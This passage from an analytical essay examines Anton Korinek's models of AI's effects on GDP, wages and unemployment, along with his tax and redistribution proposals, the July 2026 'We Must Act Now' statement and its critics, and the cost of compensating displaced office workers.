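$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

The calculation multiplies labor's share of income by the share of work that involves AI and by the saving each time AI is used. AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, so it is involved in 12 percent of all work. The saving is measured in logarithms and is equivalent to a 57 percent rise in productivity. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because higher returns attract investment and the capital stock grows by almost 14 percent more than it would without AI.

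The table gives the main assumptions, followed by the results for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to the no-AI path.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
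| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario the average wage rises, because physical work remains scarce and becomes much better paid. Office workers lose while electricians gain, which the 2024 baseline could not show because it had only one wage.

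In the results, Baumol's cost disease softens the fall in labor's share of income but does not prevent it. In the substantial scenario, automation reduces labor's share by nearly 7 percent, after allowing for new tasks. About 2 percent is regained because the remaining human tasks become relatively expensive and people spend more on them, but the higher return on capital takes away another 1.5 percent. Overall, the labor share falls by about 6 percent, from 60 to roughly 56 percent of income.

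The wage figures depend heavily on how quickly investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. In the 2024 model, too, wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

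The unemployment figures depend on how fast employers cut pay. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment among these workers would reach 24 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume a speed between the two and say that economists have not agreed on the right one. The 17.9 percent in the table depends on that assumption, so it is highly uncertain.

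The scenarios can also be criticized for leaving out falling consumer demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other businesses lose sales and may lay off workers too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent below the no-AI path. Higher pay in other occupations makes up for nearly all of that loss, which would limit the fall in spending. But people tend to spend less when they fear for their jobs, so unemployment could still rise above the 11.9 percent in the table.

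### Why AI research matters so little in one model and so much in another

In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas, the model's measure of technological knowledge, by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP, apart from a slow upward trend that would occur anyway, so when AI makes the economy about a third larger, the research budget grows by the same proportion. Because new ideas get harder to find, the larger budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 10 percent, and most of that increase would take decades.

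Korinek reached a very different result in another 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, written with Davidson, Halperin and others. The paper studies two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field of research speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. If the loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth becomes explosive. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

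The September model rules out this outcome by assumption. In the model, no field of research becomes fully automated, and physical tasks continue to hold research back. New ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI or automate further tasks. Korinek and colleagues choose AI's progress separately for each scenario, and that choice already includes any contribution from AI improving itself. They say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

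Economists still disagree about whether bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that they do not if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on innovation, contrasts this result with the work of economists who expect the hardest steps of research to limit what AI can add. Jones and Tonetti's projections show how much depends on the speed of automation. If it continues at the historical pace of private business, growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

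## The objection that the policy agenda is premature

Korinek wants governments to take some steps now and keep others ready in case AI displaces much of the workforce. Critics who call his agenda premature have mostly attacked a short public statement he helped organize in July 2026. The statement does not distinguish between the two kinds of steps.

### What Korinek wants now and what he would hold ready

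In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek described eight areas that AGI would disrupt: income distribution, education, political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition, intellectual property, the environment and international governance. Pensions and unemployment benefits, for example, usually depend on a record of paid work, so they would fail people who could no longer find any. Poorer countries could lose the advantage of cheap labor, and no existing global institution could compensate them on a large scale.

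The paper takes the arrival of AGI as given and describes problems more than it proposes laws. Korinek argues that these concerns are a good guide for policy even if AGI is not close. That argument is more convincing for taxes than for education. A tax system that relied less on wages would do little harm if AI stalled, but a country that closed universities because it expected degrees to become worthless would regret it. For the near term, Korinek himself recommends the milder step of teaching students to work with AI.

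He was more specific about taxes in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which he wrote with Lee Lockwood, a fellow economist at the University of Virginia, and first presented in September 2025. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they wrote that labor contributes about three quarters of US federal tax revenue. A 25 percent tax on wages raises 15 percent of GDP when workers receive 60 percent of income, but only about 11 percent when they receive 45 percent.

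Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely more on taxing consumption. For a worker who spends everything she earns, a consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax. If she earns $100, she can buy $80 worth of goods under either a 20 percent wage tax or a 25 percent sales tax. But someone living off existing wealth pays the sales tax and not the wage tax. Consumption taxes thus collect revenue from owners of capital without discouraging new investment.

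In a later, hypothetical stage, AI systems would run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earned. A consumption tax would not reach the reinvested earnings, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly, which would slow future growth somewhat. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. If AI systems held $100 trillion of capital that grew by 10 percent a year, a 4 percent tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year, and the capital would still grow by about 6 percent.

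The table combines the proposals in these papers with Korinek's interviews.

| When | What Korinek proposes |
|---|---|
| Now | Build expertise on AI inside government; modernize consumption taxes; learn to identify and tax monopoly profits; spread ownership of AI companies, for example through public investment funds; encourage AI that assists workers |
| If AI displaces much of the workforce | Rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on consumers' use of AI and robot services |
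| If AGI arrives | Provide income that does not depend on work; tax AI capital, computing power and robots once AI systems absorb much of the economy's output |

Korinek opposes introducing a universal basic income now. In an interview with Barbara DeLollis of Harvard Business School, reproduced in The Singju Post's *The $100 Trillion Question*, he said that it would be hugely expensive and would discourage people from working while the economy still depends on their work. If AGI arrived, he would support a basic income or something like it, such as giving everyone a stake in the economy's capital. This is compatible with his suggestion to set up a basic income system in advance, because a government can build the means of paying people without starting to pay them. He also saw little need for more AI regulation yet.

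Korinek and Lockwood describe public investment funds as insurance. They write that returns will be modest if AI stalls, and that the public will share the gains if AI transforms the economy. Their prediction of modest returns is optimistic, because a fund that bought AI shares at high prices could lose much of its money if AI stalled.

Their advice not to tax data centers or computing power in the short term suits AI companies, including Anthropic. Korinek disclosed that he holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's advisory council. The advice follows from a standard argument that taxes on productive equipment discourage investment.

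In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl questions how much preparation the tax changes need. Most rich countries already tax consumption through value-added taxes, and most governments tax capital income, so he expects them to manage the change if they have to. This is less reassuring for the United States, which has no federal value-added tax. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would agree to pay taxes, which is a serious problem for the plan's last stage.

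He worries more about displaced workers and would rather subsidize work than pay a large basic income. Korinek, who discussed that choice with Sablik the same month, said people who value the meaning they get from work would do it for a penny a day, much as retirees volunteer now. Subsidies make sense if people underestimate such benefits, or if the benefits depend on other people, as friendships at work do.

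### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On July 13, 2026, Korinek published "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. This could bring risks such as large-scale job losses, but also major gains in living standards. The statement concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

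More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000, including Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

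Acemoglu's signature is the most surprising, given his doubts about AGI. He explained on X that AI should complement people, and that the industry's focus on AGI amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work. He had refused to sign the first version and helped revise it. Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, but he signed to change AI's direction, so his support does not show that he shares Korinek's expectations.

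### Three critics of the statement

Korinek and his co-organizers do not appear to have replied directly to the statement's main critics, so any defense of his position has to draw on his other work.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected on X that policymakers would act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and wrote that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He also blamed early government intervention for killing technology in Europe.

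Korinek's tax proposals withstand this objection fairly well. He and Lockwood write that in today's economy the mix of wage taxes and broad consumption taxes matters relatively little. A gradual shift toward consumption taxes would therefore do little harm if AI fell short of expectations, apart from the extra burden on people who live off their savings. Building expertise in government would also reduce the ignorance that Cochrane complains about. But encouraging AI that assists workers, which Korinek and Lockwood list among the measures to take now, requires the kind of foresight Cochrane thinks officials lack.

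Noah Smith, an economics blogger, declined to sign the "We Must Act Now" statement because it names no actions. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), he writes that the organizers might publish specific policies later, and that people would associate him with those policies even if he rejected them. The only clue he finds to what those policies might be is the word "steer", which he attributes to Acemoglu's revisions.

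Smith thinks steering is impossible because inventors cannot predict how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Smith adds that the best economic policy may be to do nothing, since AI has done little visible damage to employment so far.

Smith is right that the statement is vague, though the complaint applies less to Korinek, who had published a detailed tax plan six months earlier. The signatories did not endorse that plan. Korinek and Lockwood's paper had already included the idea of steering, so it was not only Acemoglu's. Korinek's 2024 model cannot be used to settle Smith's doubts about whether steering works, because AI in that model advances at a fixed rate whatever governments do.

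The employment evidence is less clear than Smith suggests. Lichtenberg describes a tracker, built by Brynjolfsson and the research arm of the payroll company ADP, that shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. Smith finds that overall employment of young graduates has barely changed. Both can be true if young people are finding work in other occupations.

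Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, edited the statement instead of signing it. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he agrees that AI will probably transform the economy, though not by 2030. He rejects "upstream governance", his term for creating new institutions to deal with effects that nobody has seen yet, because the effects might be mild, existing institutions might cope, or new rules might do harm. His version still urges people to act now, but asks for the ability to respond quickly as problems arise.

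This is close to Korinek's scenario planning. The remaining disagreement is about how much governments have to build beforehand. Congress can raise unemployment benefits within weeks, but a federal consumption tax or a public investment fund could take years to set up. Korinek's warning in the Stanford announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" is persuasive for these slow measures, but much less so for rules that try to direct AI itself, because acting on a wrong guess there could do lasting damage.

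### The cost of compensating office workers

In September 2026, Korinek and his co-authors estimated how much redistribution their extreme scenario for 2030 would require. Suppose that GDP without AI would be 100, of which workers would receive 60. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher but workers receive only 45 percent of it, so their total pay hardly changes:

$$0.45 \times 1.32 \approx 0.60$$

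Capital owners receive essentially all of the extra output, and their income rises by 81 percent. Pay also shifts between groups of workers. Cognitive occupations would earn about 37 without AI, so their 31 percent loss comes to 11.6. Making up that loss would take a transfer of about 9 percent of the new GDP of 132.4.

That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers of this scale in response to technological change have "no precedent", and that workers hurt by earlier upheavals, such as competition from Chinese imports, mostly received no compensation. The economy could afford the transfers because the rise in GDP is already net of cognitive workers' losses. Even after full compensation, everyone else would be better off by about 32.

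The cost is much lower in the substantial scenario, where total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 4.6 percent and the same calculation gives a transfer of about 1.6 percent of GDP.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks Korinek and his co-authors make the adjustment look too hard. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he emphasizes that total labor income holds steady. When he extended their scenarios to ten years, workers as a whole needed a transfer only in the modest scenario.

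The extension is risky because the scenarios leave out rapid advances in robotics. If robots learned physical work during those ten years, they would threaten the occupations whose rising pay keeps the total steady. The result also depends on investors supplying capital quickly. If they respond more slowly, GDP rises by 21.3 percent and labor's share falls to 41.2 percent. Since 0.412 × 1.213 ≈ 0.50, workers as a whole lose about a sixth of their income.

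Tabarrok also expects much of the adjustment to come through retirement and career choices. A retiring accountant does not have to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing over accounting. He concedes that this will help little by 2030. In the September model, about 5 percent of workers leave the labor force each year, while cognitive employment in the extreme scenario falls by 21.5 percent in three and a half years.

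He next suggests the tax shift that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar moved from wage taxes to consumption taxes saves them 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would therefore save workers 2.75 percent of GDP.

However, that relief would go to all workers, including electricians whose wages have risen by a third. Workers in cognitive occupations receive about 43 percent of total pay in the extreme scenario. If the relief were proportional to pay, they would get about 1.2 percent of GDP, less than a seventh of what they lost. Unemployed people would pay more for what they buy but save nothing on wage taxes, and Tabarrok accepts that they would still need direct payments. He expects workers' share of consumption to match their share of income only in the long run. Until then, owners of capital may save much of their new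 income, which would leave workers paying more of the tax.

Tabarrok argues that governments can raise large sums, pointing out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020 and that Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Spending on the scale of 2020 would more than cover the losses in the substantial scenario. But both sums were below 9 percent, so neither contradicts the claim that 9 percent has no precedent. Both were also temporary, whereas cognitive workers would need support for as long as their losses lasted. Britain also compensated slaveowners rather than the people they had enslaved, so the case is poor evidence that money reaches those who most need it.

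Growth does not always make compensation easy. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario, but employers use it mainly to replace people, no new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to find jobs and capital arrives slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 percent in this case, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain.

The 9 percent estimate has its own weaknesses. It measures the pay of occupations rather than of individual people, so an accountant who becomes a well-paid electrician still adds to the apparent loss. The model also leaves out some real losses, because it assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in their new job.

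Both sides leave out the capital that office workers own, for example through their pensions. Capital income rises by about 33 in the example above, so cognitive workers as a group would roughly break even if they owned 36 percent of all capital. Someone with large retirement savings might come out ahead, while a recent graduate with none would lose a salary and gain nothing. Korinek's proposals to spread ownership would address that gap, but delay would weaken them more than his other proposals, because shares in AI companies would already be expensive by the time everyone could see that the extreme scenario was under way.
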